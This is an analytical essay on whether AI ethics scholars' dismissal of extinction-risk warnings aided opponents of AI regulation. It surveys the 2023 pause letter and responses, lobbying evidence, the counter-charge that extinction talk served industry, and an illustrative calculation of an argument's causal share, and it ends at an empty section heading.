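# Did AI Ethics Critics of Existential-Risk Warnings Help the Opponents of AI Regulation?

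## The two critiques of AI and the question between them

Since 2023, two groups of researchers who both want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have argued publicly over which dangers the rules should address. People in AI safety worry mainly that machines more capable than humans could escape human control and kill everyone, or do damage on that scale. People in AI ethics study the harm that AI systems do now, and many of them dismiss the extinction warnings as hype, speculation or a distraction. Some writers now charge that those dismissals helped companies and investors who want no binding rules.

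The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. But that emphasis determines what goes into a law. Existential-risk framing presents AI policy as mainly about preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The best-known example is the one-sentence appeal in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI ethics research starts from systems already in use. One example in Schneier and Sanders's *AI Risks* (2023) is hiring software that scores a résumé lower when it reads like a woman's.

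The two concerns lead to different kinds of law. Frontier limits are legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, meant to prevent catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed a drastic one, a government moratorium on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Present-harm regulation addresses harm already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes and labour abuse. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) mentions one such law, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which covers employers' use of AI in job interviews. A legislature can pass both kinds of law, and many people want both.

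### The quarrel of 2023

The institute, a non-profit concerned with large technological risks, dated its letter 22 March 2023 and released it on the 28th. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months, and called for the government moratorium only if they did not do so quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, among them Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the pause would not stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market.

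As evidence of AI's risks the institute cited, among other research, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper whose title likens a language model to a bird that speaks fluently without understanding what it says. On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's good ideas, such as watermarks on synthetic media. They blamed longtermism, the view that people in the far future count for as much as people alive today. They also complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power among a few people.

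"None" was too strong, since the letter's signatories did worry about propaganda, automated jobs and decisions by "unelected tech leaders", and they wanted developers to be liable for harm. They didn't mention the workers who label data or filter a model's output. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the reply with three others, told Reuters for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Other outlets soon picked this up. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* repeated the Reuters report and argued that the panic and the hype came from the same people.

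In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began to warn publicly about the technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that the public should learn to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

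Those last signatures let critics point to the companies themselves as the source of the alarm. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, the organisation Gebru founded, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. A day after the statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, made a sharper objection. If the industry leaders who signed thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, it argued, they should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair objection to an executive who claims the danger is imminent, but not to a signatory who thinks it is some years off and wants institutions in place before it arrives, which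 is roughly how the Center for AI Safety explained the statement.

The journal *Nature* joined in that June with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply from the other side, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editorial turned the complaint of a handful of scholars with a grievance against Silicon Valley into a respectable mainstream opinion that anybody could cite.

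Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. He also found that safety researchers rarely objected to the actual work of ethicists. He admits he is a partisan, and there was contempt on both sides. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records safety advocates dismissing ethicists' concerns as "pet issues" or as a fight over status. Feelings were bad enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, and thanked their advisers without naming them.

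### Where the two camps blur

Bristow and colleagues argue that AI ethics and AI safety are not two opposing teams. In the stereotypes they describe, the ethicist sees social problems with social causes, rejects the hype and holds developers responsible, while the safety researcher sees a technical problem of control, believes the hype and takes moral guidance from longtermism. Some differences are real. The deepest is probably over whether an AI system beyond human control is a serious prospect or a negligible one. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethicists give priority to the people who carry the heaviest burdens now. But both groups doubt that the companies will act responsibly, and they support many of the same policies.

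Some people hold both concerns. Brauner and Chan (2023) add, in the rest of the title of their *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that people should still talk about present harms. Even the press release for the extinction statement included a call to address the harm that people already feel. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for the pause, published a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice supporting three American policies against both present harms and emerging threats.

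The label "AI ethics critics" covers the scholars and advocates who call existential-risk framing hype, speculation or distraction and who want rules against present harms. They disagree about what AI is. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the parrots paper, is at the sceptical end. She holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she goes further and denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the pause letter's questions about nonhuman minds "nonsense", Techdirt reported, but he granted that the long-term concerns were valid and objected to people using them to divert attention from present harms. He and Sayash Kapoor have since argued, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI may transform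 society as electricity did and that people can keep control of it.

These differences matter for the charge because a lobbyist can use Bender's arguments to tell a legislator that the dangerous AI does not exist, but can use Narayanan's to say only that AI calls for a different rule. Bender herself rejects the division into two camps. In a July 2023 post, part of which OODA Loop reproduces, she called talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics ahistorical.

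The divide has outlasted the news coverage that made it famous. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers. Ethicists wrote mostly about injustice and tangible harm, and safety researchers about anticipating what more capable systems might do. Both wrote a good deal about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways the two sides deal with each other: attacking each other, ignoring each other, sharing a conference while talking past each other, and mapping their disagreements and working together where they can. They recommend the last. The sample leaves out blog posts, and its ethics papers come from two academic conferences. The 2023 quarrel ran through open letters, editorials and social media, where people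 are much ruder than in abstracts, so the overlap in research topics may make relations between the two sides look better than they are.

### A truce proposed in advance

Two years before the pause letter, Stix and Maas suggested how the camps might cooperate without settling their disagreement. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without having to agree on the reasons for it. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Their most notable precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

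People with different fears can support the same norms of caution for publishing powerful language models. One may fear misinformation next month, and another may fear what open development of far more advanced systems could lead to. Similarly, an ethicist may want restrictions on tools for mass manipulation because of commercial surveillance, while a longtermist may want them because a government with such tools might make its own values permanent.

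Stix and Maas attached a warning to this proposal that comes close to predicting the present charge. They feared that lawmakers would come to treat a quarrelling community as a set of interest groups and discount all of them, while better organised rivals imposed their own account of AI. Their evidence is historical and fairly thin. They contrast the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, who may have lost political influence because of their public feud, with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles, agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the arms treaty of 1972. Two or three cases cannot show that unity caused the scientists' success. The warning also applies to both sides, because a divided community loses influence whoever started the fight.

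They also saw that such an agreement might break down as soon as the technology changed, or cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome would be agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which hides the dispute and produces no law. In March 2023 the two sides had the basis for a concrete agreement. The pause letter called for watermarking, audits and liability, and Gebru and colleagues wanted labels on synthetic media, disclosure of training data and accountable developers. But each side was more interested in the other's reasons than in these proposals.

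### What "helped" could mean

The charge is that AI ethics critics, by describing warnings of catastrophe as hype, gave opponents of regulation a respectable argument against limits on frontier AI. Those opponents then used it to defeat or weaken the limits, and did not intend to accept regulation of present harms in exchange.

The opposing view is that the critics asked for more binding rules, and that the industry would have fought limits on frontier AI without their help. On this view, if any talk helped the companies, it was talk of extinction, which advertised their products as immensely powerful and distracted lawmakers from harms they could already regulate.

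Both views have recent advocates, but neither side has proved much. Dan Kagan-Kans, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), argues that left-wing intellectuals have taken from Bender and other academics the belief that AI is a kind of autocomplete, and that if AI is fake, nothing needs doing except to dispel the myth. Bracy, writing from within the left, largely accepts this argument in *The Critics are Right*. But Kagan-Kans draws on magazines, podcasts and social media, which provide evidence about opinion but little about lobbying.

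On the other side, Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction framing in September 2023 and a few seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months after that, by his account, she pushed to water down the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Kayser-Bril does not show that the extinction framing led to this push, and his account of the executives' motives is guesswork. Bristow and colleagues argue more carefully that existential-risk talk helps companies with publicity, recruitment and investment, even when the speakers are sincere.

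Much of the confusion comes from the word "helped", which runs together three questions:

- Was the argument available? A yes requires a public text, older than the political fight in question, from which an opponent of frontier limits could take something usable.
- Did opponents use it? Here the evidence has to be a letter, a hearing, an advertisement or a briefing in which they did.
- Did its use change an outcome? For this there must be some reason to think that a legislator or a governor would have acted differently without it.

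A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next, and the last is by far the hardest to establish, because a well-funded opponent of a bill always has other arguments available. For example, critics replied to the pause letter within three days, and no pause followed. It would be odd to blame Gebru for that, since, as Kayser-Bril points out, the executives who had signed the letter did not pause either.

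The answer also depends on who counts as an opponent. Deregulatory opponents are the companies, investors, trade groups and officials who resist binding AI rules in general. Häggström describes their intellectual wing as accelerationists, who think the great danger is that caution and overregulation will slow AI down. He names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Other people favour regulation but oppose a particular bill because they think it regulates the wrong thing. Gebru and Mitchell took a similar position on the proposed pause, attacking it and demanding different rules in the same statement. Both kinds of opponent were against SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the most capable models, and a list of a bill's opponents does not distinguish between them.

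Companies do not always favor deregulation either. Schneier and Sanders observed in 2023 that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were promoting rules that would burden start-ups more than their own companies, while large American firms were asking Europe to exempt their general-purpose models from its strictest requirements.

In June 2023 LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued together against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto. Häggström found the pairing awkward. Arguing on the same side is poor evidence that they wanted the same policy, because the debate was about whether AI poses an existential threat, and two people can answer no while wanting entirely different laws.

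## How a critic could help an opponent without meaning to

An AI ethics critic who wants a different law could still help people who want no law, in at least five ways. Opponents of limits on frontier AI could repeat the critic's argument, or cite the critic as an expert with no commercial stake. A public quarrel could divide the people who want regulation. Readers persuaded that AI is fake could stop preparing for it. Legislators could drop rules on building models in favour of rules on particular uses. People who accuse critics of helping opponents tend to treat these as one effect, but each needs its own evidence, and there is little published evidence for most of them.

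### Repeating the argument

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, urged people to focus on "current problems", such as telling whether AI had generated a piece of content, rather than "speculative future risks". Transformer's 2024 essay *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* quotes the remark. Its writer belongs to the safety camp and doubts that Meta cares about present harms at all. *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) quotes another technology executive, who opposed regulation "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening". An ethicist would answer that such harm has been happening for years. The executive dismisses imaginary scenarios, as ethicists do, but leaves out their reason for doing so.

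Neither remark shows that opponents of regulation borrowed from the critics. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had dismissed the extinction warnings on his own account, and a lobbyist can call a danger speculative without a professor's help. Better evidence of borrowing would be a direct quotation from a critic, or at least a distinctive phrase that appears in lobbying papers only after the critic published it. If opponents already used the same wording, or won their case with other arguments, the critic's work does not explain their success. According to Arnold and Toner, the companies did use other arguments. They warned that regulation would stifle innovation and let China take the lead, and they played down present harms as well as speculative ones.

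The French philosopher Bruno Latour had a similar worry about his own work. He had argued that French society accepted Pasteur's discoveries largely for social reasons and not simply because of the evidence (*The philosophy of Bruno Latour part II*, 2011), and the argument became very influential in the study of science. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), he asked whether he had been wrong to help invent the field. He recognised the arguments of people who rejected climate science, who said that facts are made by people with interests and that the certainty is for show. Latour called this "instant revisionism". Guggenheim and Potthast write in *Symmetrical twins* that his opponents could reproduce his kind of critique too easily.

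Latour's case is probably the closest scholarly parallel to the charge against the AI critics, because it involves sincere scholars, no industry money, and a style of argument that anyone can pick up. When critics answered the extinction statement by asking what its signatories had to sell, they used an argument that anyone, including an investor, can use against any warning. Latour saw a resemblance between his arguments and those of climate deniers, but he had no trail of citations linking them to his books. The AI case should be easier to check, since a lobbyist who wants to call extinction talk hype can quote a critic's actual conclusion. The evidence behind the warnings also differs. Climate scientists in 2004 had decades of measurements and broad agreement, while the extinction warnings of 2023 rested on argument and expert judgement, so a person could reject them without denying any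 established finding.

### Borrowing the expert

Legislators discount what a company says about its own product. They give the same claim more weight when it comes from a professor who attacks the company, so a critic's reputation for independence could help an opponent of regulation more than the critic's argument does.

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, made a version of this accusation in December 2024, in the Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He sorted critics of AI into people who think it "fake and sucks" and people who think it "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second group. His main example of the first was Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University who thinks large language models are overrated. Newton granted that Marcus does not quite say that AI is fake, but wrote that his arguments give people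 who do say so "academic credentials and a sheen of empirical rigor."

Marcus replied in a footnote to *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that this was like observing that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but that some murderers probably like her music. That is a fair answer about blame, but it doesn't settle whether anyone did use his standing in this way. Newton names no lobbyist or official who did, and the people he had in mind seem to have been ordinary sceptics on social media.

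The best-documented case of borrowed scientific authority is tobacco. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2011) describes a small group of senior scientists with deep connections in politics and industry who denied well-established findings about smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seeds of doubt against climate science* (2010), cigarette companies set up the Council for Tobacco Research to produce studies disputing the mainstream, and a 1969 industry memo stated the purpose as "Doubt is our product". Historians know this because litigation forced the companies to release millions of pages of documents. A passage reproduced in LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt* stresses how much the strategy relied on scientists, guided by lawyers and public relations experts.

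An AI company that cited an independent critic against a safety bill would benefit much as the tobacco industry did. The two cases differ in almost every other way. No known memo or payment connects the ethics critics with a campaign against limits on frontier AI, and Gebru and Margaret Mitchell both lost their jobs at Google in the months after a dispute over the parrots paper. The tobacco scientists wanted less regulation, while the ethics critics asked for more. So "manufactured doubt" doesn't describe what the critics did, even if an opponent of regulation later found their doubts useful.

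If an opponent cited a critic by name and title and stressed her independence, as in "even the harshest critics of Big Tech say", that suggests her reputation helped the opponent's case. The evidence would be stronger if a legislator then repeated her name. If opponents relied on their own experts, or listed her among forty other footnotes, her reputation helped them little.

### Dividing the supporters

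The 2024 Transformer essay says that AI ethicists and safety researchers bicker while the industry lobbies, and that this suits the industry. It reports that Meta had about thirty lobbyists promoting its AI agenda and that IBM had about ten working on AI full time. It also cites a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023. These figures are good evidence that companies spent heavily, but the companies would presumably have spent as much if the two camps had got along. The essay also reports that both camps supported the EU's AI Act and the American executive order of 2023. These were the two largest measures on offer, which suggests that the quarrel did less harm than the essay implies.

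Arnold and Toner, both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, make a similar charge but blame both sides equally. They say that ethicists dismiss extinction fears as shoddy thinking or a cynical trick, that many "doomers" dismiss present harms as trivial, and that together they are "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists". They point to dozens of AI bills that had stalled in Congress, though most bills on any subject do. They also point to the forums held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, which produced few concrete recommendations beyond more investment. Finally, they quote a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy", which suggests that at least some investors saw no reason to side with the ethicists.

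Their remedy resembles Stix and Maas's incompletely theorized agreement but is much more specific. They want better-paid technical staff in government, a proper science of measuring what AI systems can do, independent auditors, a public register of incidents, compulsory disclosure, and clear liability for developers. Any of these would make sense both to someone worried about hiring software and to someone worried about extinction.

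International relations theory can explain how such a split could protect the status quo without anyone changing sides. Scholars in that field call a person or state that campaigns for a new standard of behaviour a norm entrepreneur. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, adds the norm antipreneur, who defends the existing standard. Antipreneurs can win by denying that there is a problem, most simply by calling the campaigners alarmist, or, if that fails, by attacking the proposed solution. Bloomfield draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that even a discredited orthodoxy usually survives unless a credible replacement already has support.

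Bloomfield places the "competitor entrepreneur" between the two extremes. This actor agrees that something must change but wants a different rule. His example is Brazil, which responded to NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya by proposing a revised doctrine for protecting civilians. Most AI ethics critics are far closer to this type than to the antipreneur. If Legro is right, reformers who split their support between two replacements make it more likely that neither succeeds.

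However, the theory fits AI loosely. Bloomfield writes about states and entrenched norms, such as the ban on commercial whaling, which only a three-quarters vote of the International Whaling Commission can undo. In 2023 no treaty protected American AI companies' habit of releasing software without asking permission. Where no norm is entrenched, Bloomfield recommends a different model, in which rival campaigners use much the same tactics. The labels also depend on the law at the time. Japan defended the status quo on whaling until the moratorium of 1982 and has attacked it since. A company that asks Congress to override state AI laws already in force is likewise asking for change.

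Showing that the split mattered would require a bill that lost votes because one camp opposed it or stayed out of the debate, and preferably a legislator who cited the disagreement as a reason. Bills that failed despite support from both camps would count against the theory.

### Calling AI fake

Kagan-Kans's 2026 essay in *Transformer* is about complacency. He quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* describing language models as calculators, plagiarists or pattern-processors, and compares the reasoning to climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter unless one knows how it absorbs infrared radiation. He argues that "It only predicts the next word" is misleading in the same way, because a description of how a model works does not prove that its results are unimportant.

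The comparison with climate denial fits the critics' arguments, and it has become more apt as the models have improved. In autumn 2025 *n+1* forecast that progress would stall, a few weeks before three new models showed that it hadn't. The comparison is weaker as an account of the politics, because climate deniers concluded that governments should leave fossil fuels alone, while the scholars Kagan-Kans blames ask for regulation. He also lists exceptions that weaken his case. Senator Bernie Sanders was warning loudly about AI, and Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, was running for Congress on a platform that emphasized AI regulation. Bores says that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do. If left-wing politicians take AI seriously, the failure of left-wing magazines to do so may do little harm to legislation.

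Newton had complained in 2024, in much the same way, that people who call AI a bubble take comfort in the idea that it will go away. The sceptics answered at once and angrily. Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, replied that AI can work badly and be dangerous at the same time. Marx thought the real failure lay with technology journalists, who had been credulous about Uber and cryptocurrency and were now credulous about AI. Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, argued that a contest between "real" and "fake" leaves out everything one would want to know, such as who pays for the technology and whom it hurts. Ongweso thought a writer impressed by the number of people using chatbots could easily overlook deepfakes, propaganda and assassination drones. In the title, Ongweso accuses Newton in turn of unwittingly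 helping the industry.

Marcus had the best reply. He was betting that language models were running into diminishing returns, but he wrote that he would not "bet the entire species on it." He thought even a 5 per cent chance that he was wrong was reason enough to start preparing immediately, because he wanted a global treaty and treaties tend to take a decade. His prediction looks poor now, but his case for preparing did not depend on it being right.

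Others objected to how Newton grouped AI sceptics. Benjamin Riley, who writes about education, counted at least nine groups where Newton saw one camp, as Willison (2024) noted. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, held that the technology is real but the hype is manufactured. These replies show that a sceptic need not be complacent. But Newton and Kagan-Kans are also making a claim about audiences, and readers may conclude that "it's all fake" even when the author never wrote that.

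Some people who share the critics' concerns worry about how audiences receive the criticism. In December 2023 the programmer Simon Willison posted, without comment, a warning by Danilo Campos that calling AI useless destroys a critic's credibility with anyone who has found it useful (Willison 2023). Two years later Willison (2025) quoted Anil Dash, who agreed with nearly every common critique of AI but said that increasingly scathing versions of those critiques had done nothing to slow its adoption.

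In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer object from the left to the word "hype". They point out that calling AI hype means saying it can't do what the seller promises, which is a technical complaint. Much of the harm they care about would remain even if every promise were accurate or every exaggeration exposed. The US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. It will certainly flag the wrong people, but if the purpose is to frighten everybody into silence, those errors help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Similarly, an employer who tells staff that software could replace them can hold down wages even when the software is mediocre, just as cheap furniture drove out better furniture without matching its quality.

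Blix and Glimmer don't believe in thinking machines, so they can't be accused of falling for the product. They say they admire many of the people who talk about hype, and that most of them already know all this. They are unsure which words would work best, but they suggest describing the effect on pay with blunt terms such as "automated union busting" and "a machine for deskilling". Their criticism supports a milder claim than Kagan-Kans's. The word "hype" draws attention to lies told to sell the product, which are mainly a problem for investors, and away from what governments and employers do with it.

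These arguments are about what readers probably think, and asking readers could settle them. The charge would have real support if people cared less about regulating AI after reading that it is overhyped, or if unions and left-wing organisations left AI off their agendas because they expected it to collapse. It would fail if people who think AI is overrated wanted rules as strongly as everyone else. That is quite possible, since a person can want protection from a bad product.

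### Moving the rule from the model to the use

Model-level rules apply to whoever builds a model, for example by requiring safety tests before release, while application-level rules apply to whoever uses AI for a particular purpose, such as an employer who screens job applicants. People who study present harms often have good reason to prefer application-level rules, because the harms they study occur when AI is used. An opponent of limits on frontier models can agree with them, get the duty moved from a few large developers to thousands of their customers, and then fight the application-level rule too.

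Bloomfield uses the term "creative resister" for someone who makes small concessions in order to keep the rest. He takes the term from research on the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when accounting firms and credit rating agencies promoted ethical financial products and self-regulation stayed largely intact. Clegg's remark about detecting AI-generated content would make a natural opening for this tactic.

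A company's response to the next bill shows whether it is an honest advocate of application-level rules or a creative resister. A company that argued for regulating uses and then supported a law on hiring software or deepfakes meant what it said. There is some reason for suspicion, because the 2024 Transformer essay reports that a trade group for consumer technology companies appeared to have led a successful campaign that spring against Connecticut's AI bill, which dealt largely with discrimination by systems that make important decisions about people. But that is one group in one state, and nothing shows that it had earlier asked for application-level rules instead of frontier limits. Implicating the critics would also require finding the amendment or veto message that moved the duty and showing that it drew on their reasons.

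### The counter-charge

Kayser-Bril turns the accusation around. He recounts that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Most industries copied them. Meta and YouTube did so as recently as 2026, when their experts told a court that the evidence for addictive design was too weak. AI executives, however, announced that their own product might end civilisation. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the catastrophes its reactors could cause.

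He thinks talk of extinction helped the companies in two ways. It made discrimination and deepfakes look minor while European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, and it suggested that only the people who built such powerful machines could be trusted to handle them. As evidence, he contrasts von der Leyen's speech of September 2023 with American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021, which did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. Marx similarly says that Sam Altman promoted the idea of superintelligence hardest when governments began to discuss regulation after ChatGPT's release.

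The timing suggests that the executives influenced the official view of AI, but ChatGPT also came out between those documents and that speech, and its release would have changed that view whatever the executives said. Kayser-Bril writes that a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza is possible, but that the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

A second form of the counter-charge concerns actions. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, argues that nobody did more to start the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, than those who said it might kill everyone. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known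 person warning of AI doom, co-founded the conference through which DeepMind's founders reached the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel then gave them $1.85 million. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in the field.

This history damages the safety movement, but it fits poorly with Kayser-Bril's story. Torres notes that Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, and that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. Neither faced an AI Act at the time. That makes it less likely that the executives invented the fear in 2023 as a strategy, though it could be just as convenient for them if they sincerely believed it.

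The usual name for such convenience comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983), he observed that Baptists supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking that day was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competition for the day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) argued that lasting regulation of this kind needs both the moral case and the money. It added that bootleggers care about the details of a law, and would support a ban on Sunday sales but never one on Sunday drinking. Yandle's main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power station, even those burning clean coal. This pleased both the producers of dirty coal and most environmental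 groups.

Yandle's theory fits the counter-charge quite well, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as bootleggers who hope that licences and tests will burden their smaller rivals. Marc Andreessen used it this way. But in Yandle's theory, the bootleggers have to support the law. OpenAI publicly asked for regulation but, as the 2024 Transformer essay reports, lobbied to weaken the AI Act. That looks more like an ordinary company avoiding costs than a bootlegger, although it supports the suspicion that the company's public enthusiasm for rules was partly for show.

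Yandle's theory fits the charge against the ethics critics poorly. His two groups want the same law, whereas the ethics critics want a different law and the opponents of regulation want none. A closer analogy would be a Baptist who testifies against the Sunday closing bill because it leaves the bars open on Saturday, and whose testimony the bar owners welcome.

An internal company document recommending extinction talk as a way to delay other rules would confirm the counter-charge. So would a record of lawmakers dropping a rule on present harms because they had come to think extinction more urgent. The AI Act is evidence against the strongest version of the charge. Its final text, from 2024, kept its restrictions on harmful uses and added duties for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Extinction talk helped to produce some regulation, even if it was meant to avoid it.

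### Whether both can be true

The two charges concern different laws and mostly different companies. Talk of extinction could have weakened rules on present harms in 2023, and dismissing that talk could have weakened limits on frontier AI in 2024. If an industry has enough lobbyists, some can tell one committee that discrimination is trivial compared with extinction while others tell another committee that extinction is science fiction. The companies do not have to coordinate to do this. Altman warned of superintelligence while Clegg called future risks speculative, and each position suited the speaker's employer.

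In their strongest forms, however, the charges contradict each other. If talk of extinction was the industry's most successful strategy, as Kayser-Bril's title has it, then the critics who undermined that talk harmed the industry. If undermining it helped the industry, then the talk must have threatened the companies. It could have done both at different times, but then the effects partly cancel, and someone has to estimate the net effect. Clegg is a difficult case for Kayser-Bril, since one of the largest AI companies was telling people to worry less about the far future. Altman is a difficult case for the other side, because he evidently thought that talk of superintelligence would not harm his company.

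The distraction argument is also hard to combine with blaming the critics. If attention is fixed, so that time spent debating extinction is time lost to discrimination, then whenever the critics led people to take the warnings less seriously, some attention should have returned to present harms. Anyone who holds that the critics weakened limits on frontier AI and got nothing in return has to assume that the attention went to some other subject or that legislators did less.

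### How much a borrowed argument could matter

Suppose that a governor vetoes a bill on frontier models, and that opponents had quoted an AI ethics critic against it. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the chance of a veto was 0.90 with the borrowed argument and would have been 0.85 without it. The argument raised the chance by 0.05. Its share of the chance of the veto that occurred is

(0.90 − 0.85) / 0.90 ≈ 0.056,

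or about 6 per cent. In roughly 94 out of 100 such vetoes the governor would have vetoed the bill anyway. This assumes that the argument never pushed a governor towards signing. If it sometimes did, for instance by annoying someone who disliked the critic, then it could have tipped somewhat more of the vetoes than 6 per cent while saving other bills.

The same numbers look worse to the bill's supporters, whose chance of a signature fell by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10. Both descriptions are correct, and a writer who wants to blame or excuse the critics can pick the one that suits. The argument's share also depends on how close the contest was. If it had raised the chance of a veto from 0.45 to 0.50, its share would have been 10 per cent.

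Such shares do not necessarily add up to 100 percent when a governor has several reasons. If either the cost to business or the advice of experts would have been enough for a veto, removing one of them changes nothing, so each gets a share of zero. This does not mean that neither mattered, because the calculation shows only what would have happened if one argument had been absent and everything else had stayed the same.

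The 6 per cent is the argument's share, and the critic's share may be smaller because opponents might have made the same point themselves. If there was a 0.8 chance that they would have done so just as effectively had the critic published nothing, the chance of a veto without the critic is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.89. The critic's share is then 0.01 / 0.90, or about 1 per cent. It approaches 6 per cent only if the critic supplied something the opponents could not have produced, such as the word of an expert whom nobody could accuse of working for them.

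## What the critics wrote and which rules they asked for

An opponent of regulation can borrow only what a critic has written, and the critics did not all write the same thing. People often run four claims together:

- Language models understand nothing, so an AI catastrophe is a fantasy. Emily Bender holds this.
- A catastrophe is too speculative to base laws on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold this.
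- Talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm that is already happening. Bender, Timnit Gebru and the editors of *Nature* hold this, and Nick Clegg said much the same at Meta.
- Regulators should ask how much risk a model adds to what people could already do, and should mostly regulate uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor hold this, and many co-authors joined them in the first half of it.

A person can accept any of these claims without accepting the others. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect AI to become far more capable than it is now. Evidence could also persuade people who hold some of these claims more easily than people who hold others. Someone who wants regulators to measure risk may change their mind when the measurements change, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to measure it.

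### Bender's testimony

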